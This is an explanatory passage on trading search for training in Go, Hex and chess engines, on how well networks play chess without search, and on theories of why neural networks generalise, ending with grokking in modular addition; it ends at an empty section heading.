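In Go, a longer search does not always correct the network's errors. In *Analysing KataGo*, Husna and Müller (2025) tested KataGo, the strongest open-source Go engine, on endgame puzzles that a special program can solve exactly. With the strong network, the success rate rose at first and then began to fall as the search grew from 100 to 102,400 visits. In one puzzle, KataGo found a winning move after 1,600 visits but later switched to a losing one. It had given winning and losing moves similar chances of success, so further visits did little to separate them.

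### Trading training for search

Developers with a limited amount of computation can use it to train the network or to search during play. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how much of one can replace the other in Hex, a game where two players place pieces on a diamond-shaped board and the first to connect their own two sides wins. Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks on boards from 3-by-3 to 9-by-9. On the largest board, Jones saved networks at different stages of training and tested them with searches of 1 to 512 positions.

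For the same playing strength, ten times as much training replaced about 15 times as much search. As a formula:

search compute ∝ (training compute)^−1.18

A hundred times as much training would therefore replace about 225 times as much search. This trade stops once the search covers only a single position, since it can't be reduced further.

Jones had expected that improving play would take much less computation during a game than during training, and was surprised that one kind of computation could so easily substitute for the other. Jones's explanation is that a search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve the network's play across all the positions that might come up.

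Whether more training or more search uses less compute depends on how often the engine will play. An engine at about the scale of Jones's experiments might take 10¹⁶ operations to train and use 10⁹ for each move. Ten times the training would take another 9 × 10¹⁶ operations and save about 9.3 × 10⁸ on every move, so it would reduce total compute only after nearly 100 million moves. For a few thousand games, more search would use far less compute.

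Later work supports some of these findings. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) fitted a curve to some of Jones's results and used it to predict accurately how strength would grow with larger searches. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reported that strength also rises predictably with training compute in Connect Four and Pentago, another game about making lines. Neither result shows how much search extra training can replace in chess or full-sized Go, so the figure of 15 applies only to Hex on a small board.

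The KataGo puzzles suggest that extra search can be a much less efficient substitute for a stronger network in difficult positions. With 102,400 visits, the weak network solved about 60 per cent of the 22 hardest puzzles. The strong network solved about as many with no search, and roughly 75 per cent with 100 visits. Each visit took about 53 times as long with the strong network, but the weak network's 102,400 visits still took roughly 19 times as much computing time as the strong network's 100.

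## How well networks play new positions without search

Leela's strong network picked good moves in simple endings without search. A whole game is a harder test, because one bad move among forty can lose it. Ruoss and colleagues used games and puzzles to measure how well a transformer could reproduce Stockfish's evaluations without searching. They released their training data publicly as ChessBench, including the 15.3 billion move values described earlier. Stockfish spent 50 milliseconds on each value, which adds up to about 24 years of computing.

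### Three training targets

Ruoss and colleagues compared three ways for a network to learn from Stockfish. An action-value network receives a position and one legal move, and predicts the player's chance of winning after that move. To choose a move, the program runs the network once for every legal move and plays the one with the highest prediction. A state-value network receives only a position. The program runs it on the position after each legal move and plays the move that leaves the opponent with the lowest predicted chance of winning. Behavioural cloning trains the network to predict Stockfish's best move directly, so choosing a move takes only one run.

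Choosing a move by value still means comparing every legal move. The state-value program in effect searches the tree one move deep. "Without search" here means only that no program searches through the opponent's replies.

In a trial with 9-million-parameter networks and data from a million games, the action-value network solved 83 per cent of puzzles, the state-value network 78 per cent and the cloning network 66 per cent. But the action-value network had more training data, because the same games supply about 30 times as many move values as positions. When all three networks trained on 40 million examples, the two value networks were equally strong and the cloning network was about 250 Elo weaker, probably because its training data identified only the best move and didn't show how good the others were. Ruoss and colleagues chose action values for their main networks.

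### Results

They then ran a tournament with 400 games between each pair of programs. They also tested each program on 10,000 Lichess puzzles, counting a puzzle as solved only if every move was right.

| Program | Tournament Elo | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 9 million parameters | 2025 | 88.9% |
| Transformer, 136 million | 2259 | 94.5% |
| Transformer, 270 million | 2299 | 95.4% |
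| AlphaZero, policy only | 1777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero, value only | 1992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero, 400 simulations | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela, policy only | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela, value only | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Leela, 400 simulations | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish 16, 50 ms per legal move (the teacher) | 2711 | 99.8% |

Choosing moves by value instead of policy gained AlphaZero 215 points and Leela 126. A search of 400 simulations added another 478 points for AlphaZero and 440 for Leela. The largest transformer played as well as Leela did when choosing by policy, but worse than Leela did when choosing by value. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training methods, because Leela and AlphaZero also received the earlier moves of the game, while the transformers received only the current position.

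### One network, two ratings

On Lichess, the 270-million-parameter network reached a rating of 2895 in blitz (fast games) against people, but only 2299 against bots, which are programs with their own accounts. Ruoss and colleagues suggest, without testing it, that the two groups' ratings may have diverged because people on Lichess rarely play bots. They also suggest, again without a test, that bots may punish tactical mistakes more reliably. Chess masters who reviewed the games found that most losses to bots resulted from a single tactical blunder.

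The remaining reason is that people tend to resign lost positions, while bots play on. The network sometimes had trouble finishing a won game, because the training data gave every forced checkmate a value of 100 per cent, whether it took three moves or ten. With several winning moves in the same bin, the network could drift from one plan to another. To work around this, the researchers consulted Stockfish, which does use search, when the network rated its top five moves above 99 per cent. If Stockfish agreed, the program played Stockfish's choice among them.

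In the tournament, where both faced the same opponents, the network was rated 412 points below its Stockfish teacher. Its separate rating of 2895 is higher than the 2713 that Stockfish reached against bots, but this does not mean that the network outplayed Stockfish.

Ruoss and colleagues call a Lichess blitz rating of 2895 grandmaster level. In *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026), Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski prefer "master", because online ratings run well above over-the-board ratings and nobody has tested these networks in long games. The only result they found outside Lichess blitz was a five-game exhibition, reported in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026), in which a Leela network without search won every game against a player rated above 2100.

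### Could the network have memorised its answers?

In the test games, 14.7 per cent of positions also appeared in the training data, mostly from openings, compared with 1.33 per cent of the puzzles. Even if the largest network had memorised the answers to all 133 of those puzzles, it must still have solved 95.3 per cent of the others. It also lacked room for a complete table of answers. At 32 bits per parameter, it could store about half a bit for each training example, while identifying one of 128 bins can take up to seven bits.

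Ruoss and colleagues conclude that memorisation cannot explain the results. Their evidence rules out exact lookup, but the networks could still be evaluating positions by their similarity to training examples. Lichess players often reach the same pawn formations and the same attacks on a castled king, so many new middlegames closely resemble some of the 530 million training positions, and a count of exact matches misses these resemblances. Puzzles make a crude version of the similarity account less likely, because moving one pawn can turn a winning sacrifice into a blunder. On the other hand, the smallest network was much weaker at Chess960, a variant that shuffles the starting pieces.

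Another trial suggests that variety in the training data matters more than repetition. The researchers normally removed duplicate positions. When they let common positions appear as often as they do in real games, a small network's puzzle accuracy fell from 83 to 50 per cent.

### Size, data and the gap to Stockfish

Larger networks played better, but with diminishing returns. Going from 9 million to 136 million parameters added 234 Elo, and roughly doubling the size again added 40. More training games also helped. Depth mattered even when the number of parameters was the same. A network with 2 layers solved 55 per cent of puzzles and one with 16 solved 81 per cent, while 32 layers brought no further gain. This fits the idea that good answers require several steps of computation, though it does not show what those steps are.

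Giving Stockfish ten times as long to label each move barely changed a small network's puzzle accuracy, so label quality was not the main limit, at least for that network. The largest network is rated 412 points below Stockfish, its teacher, and would be expected to score about 0.09 per game against it. Ruoss and colleagues say it is unclear whether more scale would close this gap.

A later test produced a different order. Badanin (2026), in *CHSM8*, played the three networks against a version of Stockfish limited to a rating of 2000. The 9-million network rated 2403, the 270-million network 2505 and the 136-million network 2584. The matches were very one-sided, and the 79-point gap between the two larger networks corresponds to scores of about 95 and 97 per cent. These ratings are too sensitive to the choice of opponent to show that the 136-million network is better than the 270-million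 one, but they make the 40-point advantage in the original tournament less certain.

### Attention designed for a chessboard

Later networks play better with much less computation. Monroe and colleagues' Chessformer has 191 million parameters and learned from games that Leela had played against itself using search. In a tournament that fixed the 270-million-parameter transformer's rating at 2299, Chessformer was rated 2374 when it chose moves by policy and 2466 when it chose them by value. The policy version needed about a fiftieth of the transformer's arithmetic per move. An older convolutional Leela network of similar size, different from the one in the table, was rated 2096 by policy and 2168 by value.

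Much of the design concerns how the network represents the positions of squares, because attention does not account for position unless the designers add that information. Ruoss and colleagues' transformers learned a fixed label for each place in the input, including each square. Many other transformers weaken attention between tokens that are far apart. Monroe and Chalmers point out that this suits language and images better than chess, where any square on a bishop's diagonal may be relevant to it, however distant.

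Chessformer adds a geometric attention bias to the score between squares i and j:

score = (qᵢ · kⱼ) / √d + bᵢⱼ

The first term is standard attention. It compares two lists of d numbers, which the network computes from the activations of the two squares. The second term, b, comes from the whole board. The network compresses the position into 256 numbers and uses them to compute 256 weights for each attention head. It then multiplies each of 256 templates by its weight and adds up the results. Each template is a 64-by-64 table, learned during training, with one number for every pair of squares.

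Because the weights depend on the position, a head can change its role during a game. In one head, the bias covers many kinds of piece movement early on and mostly king moves near the end, when the king becomes an active piece. Small networks with geometric attention bias were 83 Elo stronger than those that learn a fixed label for each square. A network of 2.5 million parameters with the bias was about as strong as one of 3.7 million with fixed labels.

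The full Leela engine gained 105 to 112 Elo when Chessformer replaced the convolutional network, so improving a network's play without search also improves its play with search. Search still adds far more than any of these design changes. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) reports that one network was rated 1,658 Elo using its policy alone and 3,251 with 100,000 searches per move.

### Puzzle skill and playing strength

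Many studies of these networks rely on puzzles, which are quick to score but can be a misleading measure of playing strength. Leela's policy and the 270-million transformer have almost the same tournament rating, yet the transformer solves far more puzzles. Miłosz and colleagues found a larger discrepancy when they continued training the released Chessformer. One version, trained further only on puzzles, raised its puzzle accuracy from 93.9 to 96.8 per cent but lost about 258 Elo. One possible reason is that a puzzle always has a winning move, while most positions in a game do not. Habits that help in puzzles, such as looking for a sacrifice, could then lead to bad moves elsewhere.

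The best version trained by having the network play itself without search gained only about 17 Elo, and some of that may be luck, because many settings were tried.

The original network's accuracy on forced checkmates falls with their length:

| Moves to checkmate | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved without search | 99.9% | 98.8% | 92.6% | 77.2% | 58.0% |

The extra chances for error in longer puzzles explain only part of the fall. After the right first move in a mate in five, a mate in four remains, and the network solves 77 per cent of mates in four. If the puzzles are otherwise comparable, this implies that it finds the first move in only about 75 per cent of mates in five, compared with 99 per cent of mates in two. In 71 per cent of its failures on puzzles, the right move was its second choice, so a search guided by this policy would usually examine that move early.

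### Playing better than the players in the data

Ruoss and colleagues' network outplayed most of the people whose games it trained on, which is unsurprising because it learned its answers from Stockfish. Chessformer learned from moves that Leela chose using search, and became stronger than the network that guided that search. It is more surprising when a network trained only to imitate people's moves plays better than any of those people.

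In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained 50-million-parameter networks on the written moves of Lichess games, without giving them a picture of the board or the rules. They trained one network only on games by players rated up to 1000, and two others with limits of 1300 and 1500. The first two networks reached ratings of around 1500, well above anyone in their data. The third did not exceed 1500.

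The effect depends on a setting called temperature, τ, which controls how the program picks a move from the network's probabilities. Usually, the program raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose that 40 per cent of players find the right move in some position, while 30 per cent make one mistake and 30 per cent another. A network that imitates them perfectly gives the moves probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. At a temperature of 1, it plays the right move 40 per cent of the time. At 0.5 this rises to 47 per cent, at 0.1 to 90 per cent, and near zero to almost 100 per cent. At a low temperature, the program is in effect taking a vote among the players, which the right move wins because the other players are split between two mistakes.

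Zhang and colleagues prove that a network that imitates its players perfectly cannot beat the best of them at a temperature of 1, assuming that every player contributes equally and faces the same positions. The network's moves then have the average quality of all the players' moves, which cannot exceed the quality of the best player's. At low temperatures the network can beat the best player if the most popular moves are better overall than that player's. This can happen even with data from a single player, if that player usually knows the right move but sometimes plays at random.

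In 100 games played by the network trained only on games by 1000-rated players, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice from 23 to 30 per cent. The average chance of winning rose by only about 2 percentage points per move, but by much more in a few positions. This fits the idea that weaker players often play reasonably until they make one serious mistake, and that a low temperature removes such mistakes by acting as a vote among the players.

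A vote does not help when most players make the same mistake. Zhang and colleagues think this is why the third network did not surpass the players it was trained on. In common positions, the moves in its training games were less varied than those in the other two sets, which fits their explanation, but three datasets are not much evidence. The ratings are also approximate, because they come from 300 games per network against Stockfish, not against people.

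Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, tested the voting effect outside chess. They invented a large set of facts and simulated 100 experts, each of whom knew only 20 per cent of them and made random errors about the rest. A language model trained on the experts' writing answered more than 80 per cent of questions correctly. The researchers also describe two other ways a model can surpass the experts. If specialists write mainly about what they know, a model can learn each subject from the people who know it. A model might also combine facts known to different experts to answer a question that none of them could, but only if it has learned a structure that connects the facts.

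Voting alone adds no ideas beyond those the players already had, and Zhang and colleagues say that their results are not evidence of new abstract reasoning. Voting also does not fully explain the chess result, because their proofs assume that every player has a choice of move for every position, and in a new middlegame there are no recorded moves to count. So the network has to combine moves that people chose in other positions, which requires treating some positions as alike. Zhang and colleagues found that its activations group positions partly by who is winning, but their theory does not explain how training produces a grouping that leads to good moves.

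## Why fitting past data carries over to new cases

Many settings of a network's parameters give an equally low loss on the training examples, and some of them would give useless answers on anything new. But training usually finds settings that also work on new cases. Much of the research into why this happens uses small image classifiers, which researchers can train thousands of times.

### Networks that fit random labels

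In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained networks on labelled pictures, then replaced every label with a random one and trained the same networks again. They used CIFAR10, which has 50,000 training pictures in 10 classes, and ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million in 1,000 classes.

| Pictures | Labels | Correct in training | Correct in testing |
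|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | True | 100% | 85.75% |
| CIFAR10 | Random | 100% | 9.78% |
| ImageNet | True | 99.5% | 59.8% |
| ImageNet | Random | 95.2% | 0.11% |

The CIFAR10 network had about 1.65 million parameters, or 33 for each training picture. It memorised the random labels perfectly but did no better than guessing on the test pictures.

The ability of neural networks to fit random labels was a problem for a standard explanation of generalisation. Older theories rated a type of model by the range of patterns it could fit. If a model could fit few patterns, its success on the training data was unlikely to be luck. A network that can fit random labels gets the worst possible rating, even when it trains on true labels and generalises well.

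The usual precautions against overfitting don't explain the result either. A penalty on large parameters raised the CIFAR10 test score only from 85.75 to 86.03 per cent. Training on randomly cropped copies of the pictures raised it to 89.3 per cent, but the network already generalised without either precaution. When only some of the labels were random, the networks still fitted every label, and test errors rose steadily with the share of random labels. The networks had therefore learned the pattern that remained while memorising the random labels.

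### Double descent

Adding parameters often does make a model worse, as the same theories suggest, but only up to a point. As a model grows, its test error may fall, then rise as it starts to fit accidental details, and then fall again once it is large enough to fit the training data exactly. Researchers call this double descent. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) reports that descriptions of it go back at least to 1989 and that it also occurs in simple linear models.

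A linear model with two weights shows how extra parameters can help. Suppose it predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and its only training example has x₁ = x₂ = 1 and a correct answer of 2. Any weights that add up to 2 fit perfectly, including (1, 1) and (100, −98). For a new input with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0.9, the first pair gives 1.9 and the second gives 11.8. Gradient descent starting from zero reaches (1, 1), because the two features are equal in the training example and so each step changes both weights by the same amount. This is also the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights.

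When a linear model has just enough weights to fit its data, there is only one solution, and it may need very large weights to reproduce every error in the data. With more weights, there are many solutions, and gradient descent can reach one with smaller weights. Wilson gives a similar explanation for neural networks. As a network grows, solutions that still fit the data after small changes to the parameters take up more of the available space, so training is more likely to find one.

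Small weights are only part of the explanation. In a test on handwritten digits, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues found that preprocessing the images nearly doubled the overall size of a linear model's weights, from 220 to 390, yet halved its test error. Extra parameters can still hurt when data is scarce, as Ruoss and colleagues saw when they trained chess networks on only 10,000 games.

### A guarantee for simple solutions

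Wilson argues that a different and equally old type of theory does account for these results. It gives each possible solution h a weight P(h) before anyone sees the data, with all the weights adding up to at most 1. If errors are measured from 0 to 1 and there are n independent training examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ:

true error ≤ training error + √((log 1/P(h) + log 1/δ) / 2n)

The true error is the average error on new cases from the same source as the training examples. The logarithms are natural ones.

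For a single solution chosen in advance, the probability that its training error is more than ε below its true error is at most e^(−2nε²). But a training program chooses its solution after seeing the data, so it might choose one whose training error is low by chance. The guarantee therefore has to hold for every solution at once. The proof assigns each solution h a failure probability of δ × P(h). Setting e^(−2nε²) equal to this and solving for ε gives the square root in the formula. Because the weights P(h) add up to at most 1, the probability that the guarantee fails for at least one solution is at most δ.

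One natural choice is to give a solution that takes b bits to describe a weight of about 2^(−b), so that simple solutions get more weight. With a million examples and δ = 0.01, a solution of 100,000 bits has a gap between training and true error of at most

√((69,315 + 4.6) / 2,000,000) ≈ 0.19

For a solution of 10,000 bits, the gap is at most about 0.06.

The formula does not include the number of parameters, so a large network can have a good guarantee if its parameters compress into a short description. The CIFAR10 network that memorised random labels cannot be compressed like this, because recording 50,000 random choices among ten classes takes about 166,000 bits. With n = 50,000, the formula then gives a gap of 1.07, which guarantees nothing. The bound therefore distinguishes the two cases, which the older theories could not do.

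For large networks, a useful guarantee requires extreme compression. At 32 bits per parameter, the 270-million-parameter chess network of Ruoss and colleagues takes up 8.6 billion bits. If each of the 10 million games counts as one example, because positions from the same game are not independent, the bound allows a gap of about 17 between the error on past data and the error on new cases, although an error can't exceed 1. Reducing the gap to 0.1 would require compressing the network to about 36 kilobytes. Bounds for image classifiers have come closer to being useful. Wilson cites one that puts the error of a CIFAR10 model with millions of parameters at no more than 16.6 per cent, with at least 95 per cent probability.

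### A soft preference for simplicity

Wilson attributes both double descent and the random-label results to a soft inductive bias. A model with such a bias can represent very complicated solutions, but it learns a simple one if that fits the data.

Wilson illustrates this with a polynomial, w₀ + w₁x + w₂x² and so on up to a high power. The training loss includes a penalty of γʲwⱼ² for each coefficient, with γ greater than 1. If γ is 2, a coefficient of 1 adds 2 to the loss when it is on x, but 32,768 when it is on x¹⁵. Given points on a straight line, the model fits the line. Given random points, it uses the high powers to pass through every point. Like a neural network, it can fit noise perfectly and still generalise from data with a pattern. Wilson also used a Gaussian process, a statistical method that does not need a neural network, to reproduce the experiment with partly random CIFAR10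 labels.

These examples are good evidence that a model can both memorise and generalise, and that networks aren't the only models that do. They don't explain why training a network tends to produce simple solutions. For the polynomial, Wilson wrote a preference for simplicity into the loss, whereas ordinary network training has no term for the length of a solution's description. The bound applies once training has found a compressible solution, but it doesn't predict that training will find one. Wilson calls it an open question why larger networks seem to have a stronger tendency towards simple solutions.

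Wilson accepts that neural networks are distinctive in other ways. They learn their own features, and transformers work well across very different kinds of data. Language models can learn a new task from examples in their input, without a change to their parameters. Neural networks also show mode connectivity, which means that a path of parameter settings with almost no training loss often links two separately trained networks, although the networks along it give different answers on new inputs. Wilson mentions but does not try to explain grokking, in which a network memorises its training data and begins to generalise only much later.

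### Training procedure or architecture

Many researchers think gradient descent is the reason training finds solutions that generalise well. The survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) sets out this view. In the linear model with two weights, for example, gradient descent found (1, 1) without any instruction to keep the weights small. The rival explanation, the volume hypothesis, is that most parameter settings that fit the data generalise well because of the network's architecture, so almost any method of finding one would work.

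In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues tested whether networks need gradient descent to generalise. Their "guess-and-check" program draws all the parameters at random, checks whether the network gets every training example right, and starts again if not. With few training examples, the networks it found did about as well on test data as those trained by gradient descent. Wilson relies partly on this result to argue that gradient descent is not essential to generalisation.

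Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found a flaw in the comparison. They trained 2,000 networks by each method to tell handwritten 0s from 7s, using 16 training images. The guess-and-check networks averaged 82.8 per cent on test images. Gradient descent averaged 83.6 per cent when it started from the same large random parameters that Chiang and colleagues used, but 96.3 per cent with a standard starting scale. Large parameters produce extreme outputs, so the loss becomes tiny as soon as every answer is right, and training nearly stops. With smaller parameters, training continues and moves the boundary between the classes further from the examples. The scale makes no difference to guess-and-check, because multiplying all the parameters of a layer by the same positive number leaves the answers unchanged.

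In this experiment, gradient descent found much better solutions than a typical random one. When Peleg and Hein continued training the guess-and-check networks by gradient descent, almost all of them improved. Adding more units to each layer helped gradient descent but not guess-and-check.

Sixteen images is a very small training set, and the method cannot handle many more. A program guessing labels by coin flips would get all 16 right about once in 65,000 tries, and each further image doubles the number of tries needed. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) estimates the odds for a large network at one in 1 followed by 360 million zeros. Such odds rule out testing the volume hypothesis on large networks by guessing, but they do not refute it, because the hypothesis compares only settings that already fit the data.

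Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, found a way to use more data. They restricted every parameter to +1 or −1 and had a program wander through the possible networks, flipping a few parameters at a time. The program steered away from combinations of training and test accuracy that it had already visited often. From its visits, the researchers could estimate how many networks have each combination, including very rare ones. For one network of about 76,000 parameters, trained on handwritten digits in ten classes, test accuracy was as follows:

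| Training images | Typical random network that fits | Gradient descent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 points |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 points |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 points |

Pakman and colleagues conclude that gradient descent matters most when data is scarce, and that the architecture matters more as data grows. This would reconcile the findings of Peleg and Hein with a study on larger datasets that supported the volume hypothesis. But the conclusion depends on how one measures the advantage of gradient descent. With 30 images of these digits, the random network made 1.7 times as many mistakes as the one trained by gradient descent, and with 600 it made 2.2 times as many. The ratio also rose for the other two networks tested on digits, but it fell for all three on pictures of clothing. So the evidence that the advantage disappears with more data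 is mixed.

### What theory adds about width, depth and random choice

*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) proves results for a simplified problem in which a model reconstructs a table of numbers from partial measurements. Suppose every row is a multiple of the first. If the first row is 1, 2 and the second starts with 3, the missing number must be 6. A model can fill the gap if it is biased towards tables like this, but not if it treats each number as independent.

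The model multiplies several random tables together. If it is very wide, the numbers in the product become almost independent, so fitting the measurements gives no information about the rest. Guess-and-check then does no better than ignoring the data, although gradient descent is known to succeed in some of these cases. If the model is very deep, the rows of the product become nearly multiples of one another, and guess-and-check finds the right answer with a probability that approaches 1 as depth increases.

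The proof about depth covers only models without nonlinear functions, and the proof about width excludes models that use ReLU, the common function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Peleg and Hein found that extra depth made guess-and-check worse on images, and Pakman and colleagues found mixed effects. The result for depth therefore does not carry over reliably to ordinary networks.

Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, studied networks that do use that function. They suppose that a small network, with w units in each of d layers, could explain the data. A much larger network has W units in each of D layers, and its parameters are a uniformly random choice among all those that fit the n training examples. They prove that its error is at most of the order of

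w × d × W × D / n

leaving out constants and logarithms.

A large network can contain a small one in a vast number of ways. If the extra units always output zero, the parameters applied to their outputs can take any value without affecting the answer. Solutions that copy the small network therefore take up far more of the parameter space than solutions that fit the examples by accident. For a small network of width 10 and depth 2 and a large one of width 1,000 and depth 10, the product of the widths and depths is 200,000, compared with roughly 9 million parameters in the large network. A version of the result also holds when some labels are wrong.

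Madhow and Wang call this way of choosing a network unrealistic, but use it to isolate what the architecture contributes. Their result shows that this contribution can be large even without gradient descent. However, the result cannot explain why widening a network often improves it, because the bound gets worse as W increases.

This work suggests that both the architecture and gradient descent favour solutions that generalise. How much each contributes depends on the network and the data, and the experiments all used networks smaller than those that play chess.

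### Comparing a new input with the training examples

Another approach is to ask how each training example affects the answer to a new input. In *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, Domingos follows these effects through training to derive the formula behind the memory account of generalisation.

Consider a network with two parameters. Suppose that small increases in them would change its answer for a new position at rates of 0.3 and −0.2, and its answer for a training position at rates of 0.5 and 0.1. Multiplying the matching rates and adding the results gives the similarity of the two positions at that moment:

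0.3 × 0.5 + (−0.2) × 0.1 = 0.13

If the answer for the training position is too low, gradient descent changes the parameters to raise it. With a step size of 0.1 and a loss that falls at a rate of 1 as the answer rises, the answer for the new position rises by about 0.1 × 0.13 = 0.013. The sum of these changes, over all training steps and examples, is the difference between the network's final answer and its answer before training.

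The equality is exact only in the limit of infinitely small steps. Domingos extends it to training on batches of examples, but leaves open whether it holds for other variants of gradient descent or for larger steps. The weight on each training example also depends on the new input, whereas in an ordinary kernel machine it is fixed. *The Quantum Path Kernel* (2022) notes that researchers still debate whether this makes the trained network something more general than a kernel machine.

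Domingos takes the result as a reason to doubt that deep learning works by discovering new features. Wilson considers learned features the main thing that distinguishes neural networks from other models, and describes them as a learned measure of similarity. For example, two photographs of faces turned at the same angle can differ in almost every pixel, yet a network trained to estimate the angle can give them similar activations. The two positions are closer than they sound, because the rates of change in Domingos's formula change as the network trains.

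How a system measures similarity strongly affects its accuracy on new cases. On CIFAR10, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues fitted the training labels exactly with a kernel machine that compared raw pixels, and it got 46 per cent of test pictures wrong. When they first passed the pictures through a network with random, untrained filters, the error fell to 17 per cent. Their trained network, under comparable conditions, got about 14 per cent wrong. Much of the useful similarity on these pictures therefore came from the network's architecture, before any training. The same may not hold in chess.

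### Interpolation and extrapolation

People often describe networks as good at interpolation, or filling in between known cases, and poor at extrapolation, or going beyond them. If the known cases are the numbers 3 and 8, then 5 is interpolation and 12 is extrapolation. When each case is a list of numbers, interpolation is usually defined as a new case being a weighted average of training cases, with no negative weights and the weights adding up to 1. The set of all such averages is called the convex hull of the training cases.

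Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argue that networks almost never interpolate, if interpolating means predicting for a point inside the convex hull of the training data. For points spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions, a new point is likely to fall inside the hull only if there are more than about 2^(d/2) / d training points, or about 11 trillion for 100 dimensions. They found the same pattern in real pictures and in a trained network's activations. When they looked at 30 of the network's 512 activations, at most 14 per cent of test pictures fell inside the hull on any of three datasets.

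Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, disagrees, having found that most test cases did fall inside the hull of the training data in the last hidden layer of typical networks. Distance from the training data also predicted accuracy better than whether a case was inside the hull, so the problem may be defining interpolation by the hull.

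If a chess network's input describes each square with zeros and ones, as in Monroe and colleagues' networks, no new position can be a weighted average of different positions, because the average would contain fractions. Every new position is then an extrapolation, even if it differs from a training position by one pawn move. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) notes in its appendix that new cases can require extrapolation in this sense even when they come from the same source as the training data.

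The generalisation bound assumes that new cases arise in the same way as the training examples and with the same frequencies, and it limits only the average error. Mészáros and colleagues removed unusual boards, such as those with three white queens, from their training data. These boards had made up 0.43 per cent of positions, so a network could get every one of them wrong and its error on the original mix would rise by no more than 0.43 percentage points. The bound therefore guarantees nothing on a test made up entirely of such boards, however simple the network's solution and however many ordinary games it has learned from.

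## Memorised cases, rules of thumb and general procedures: networks that have been taken apart

Theories of generalisation explain why training tends to find solutions that work on new cases, but not what those solutions are. Researchers have taken some networks apart to find out, and have found examples of memorisation, heuristics and general procedures. The networks that Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained on random labels are a clear case of memorisation. The best-understood general procedure comes from networks that learned a simple kind of addition.

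### Modular addition and grokking

Modular addition works like adding hours on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, 8 + 7 is 3, because the count starts again after 12. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add on a clock with 113 numbers, which gives 12,769 possible questions. They used 30 per cent of the questions for training and the rest for testing.

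The networks soon answered every training question correctly but still got most test questions wrong. After about 10,000 epochs, or passes through the training data, test accuracy rose to nearly 100 per cent. This delayed improvement is called grokking. Training included weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each step. Without it or a similar restraint, these networks did not grok.

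Nanda and colleagues worked out the method from the network's parameters. The network turns each number into an angle, adds the two angles and compares the total with the angle of every possible answer. On a 12-hour clock, for example, each hour is 30 degrees, so 8 becomes 240 degrees and 7 becomes 210. The total is 450 degrees, a full turn plus 90, and 90 degrees is the angle of 3.

The network represents an angle by its cosine and sine, which together give a point on a circle. It adds angles x and y using two identities from school trigonometry:

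cos(x + y) = cos x · cos y − sin x · sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x · cos y + cos x · sin y

For 240 and 210 degrees, these give a cosine of 0 and a sine of 1, which is the point at 90 degrees. The network then scores each possible answer by cos(x + y − z), where z is the angle of that answer. The right answer scores 1 and all others score less.

With a single circle, the right answer wins only narrowly, because its neighbours on the clock score 0.87. The network therefore uses several circles with different steps between consecutive numbers. Suppose a second circle uses steps of 150 degrees:

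| Possible answer to 8 + 7 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score with 30-degree steps | 0.5 | 0.87 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Score with 150-degree steps | 0.5 | −0.87 | 1 | −0.87 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Total | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | −2 |

The right answer now leads by 1 instead of 0.13. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely used five circles. The method works for any pair of numbers, whether or not the pair was in the training data.

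They tested this account by ablation, which means removing part of a computation and seeing what changes. Removing any of the five circles from the output made the network's answers much worse. Removing everything else lowered the loss by 70 per cent, so the rest had been slightly harmful. They also replaced 433 of the network's 512 hidden units with short formulas of sines and cosines, and accuracy did not change.

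Ablation also showed when the method developed. During the first 1,400 epochs, the network fitted the training questions without using the five circles, so it must have memorised the answers. Over the next 8,000 epochs, removing the circles increasingly damaged its training answers, although its test results hardly changed. Test accuracy jumped only after that, as weight decay removed the remaining memorised answers. The network had therefore built the general method well before its test score improved. This measurement depends on knowing which circles the finished network uses, so it could not have been used to predict the jump.

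Tan, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Neural Collapse*, offer an explanation of why networks settle on a circle. For a clock with 97 numbers, their networks placed the answers on a circle, which needs only two dimensions. A standard theory of classifiers predicts that a network will spread the answers over 96 dimensions, which keeps them as far apart as possible. They show that the extra separation lowers the loss by a limited amount, however many answers there are, while the weight-decay penalty for it grows in proportion to the number of answers. With enough weight decay, the circle has the lower total of loss and penalty. This is an example of the preference for simple solutions discussed earlier, although part of the proof assumes that the last layer has already settled into two dimensions.

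### Whether every network finds the same method

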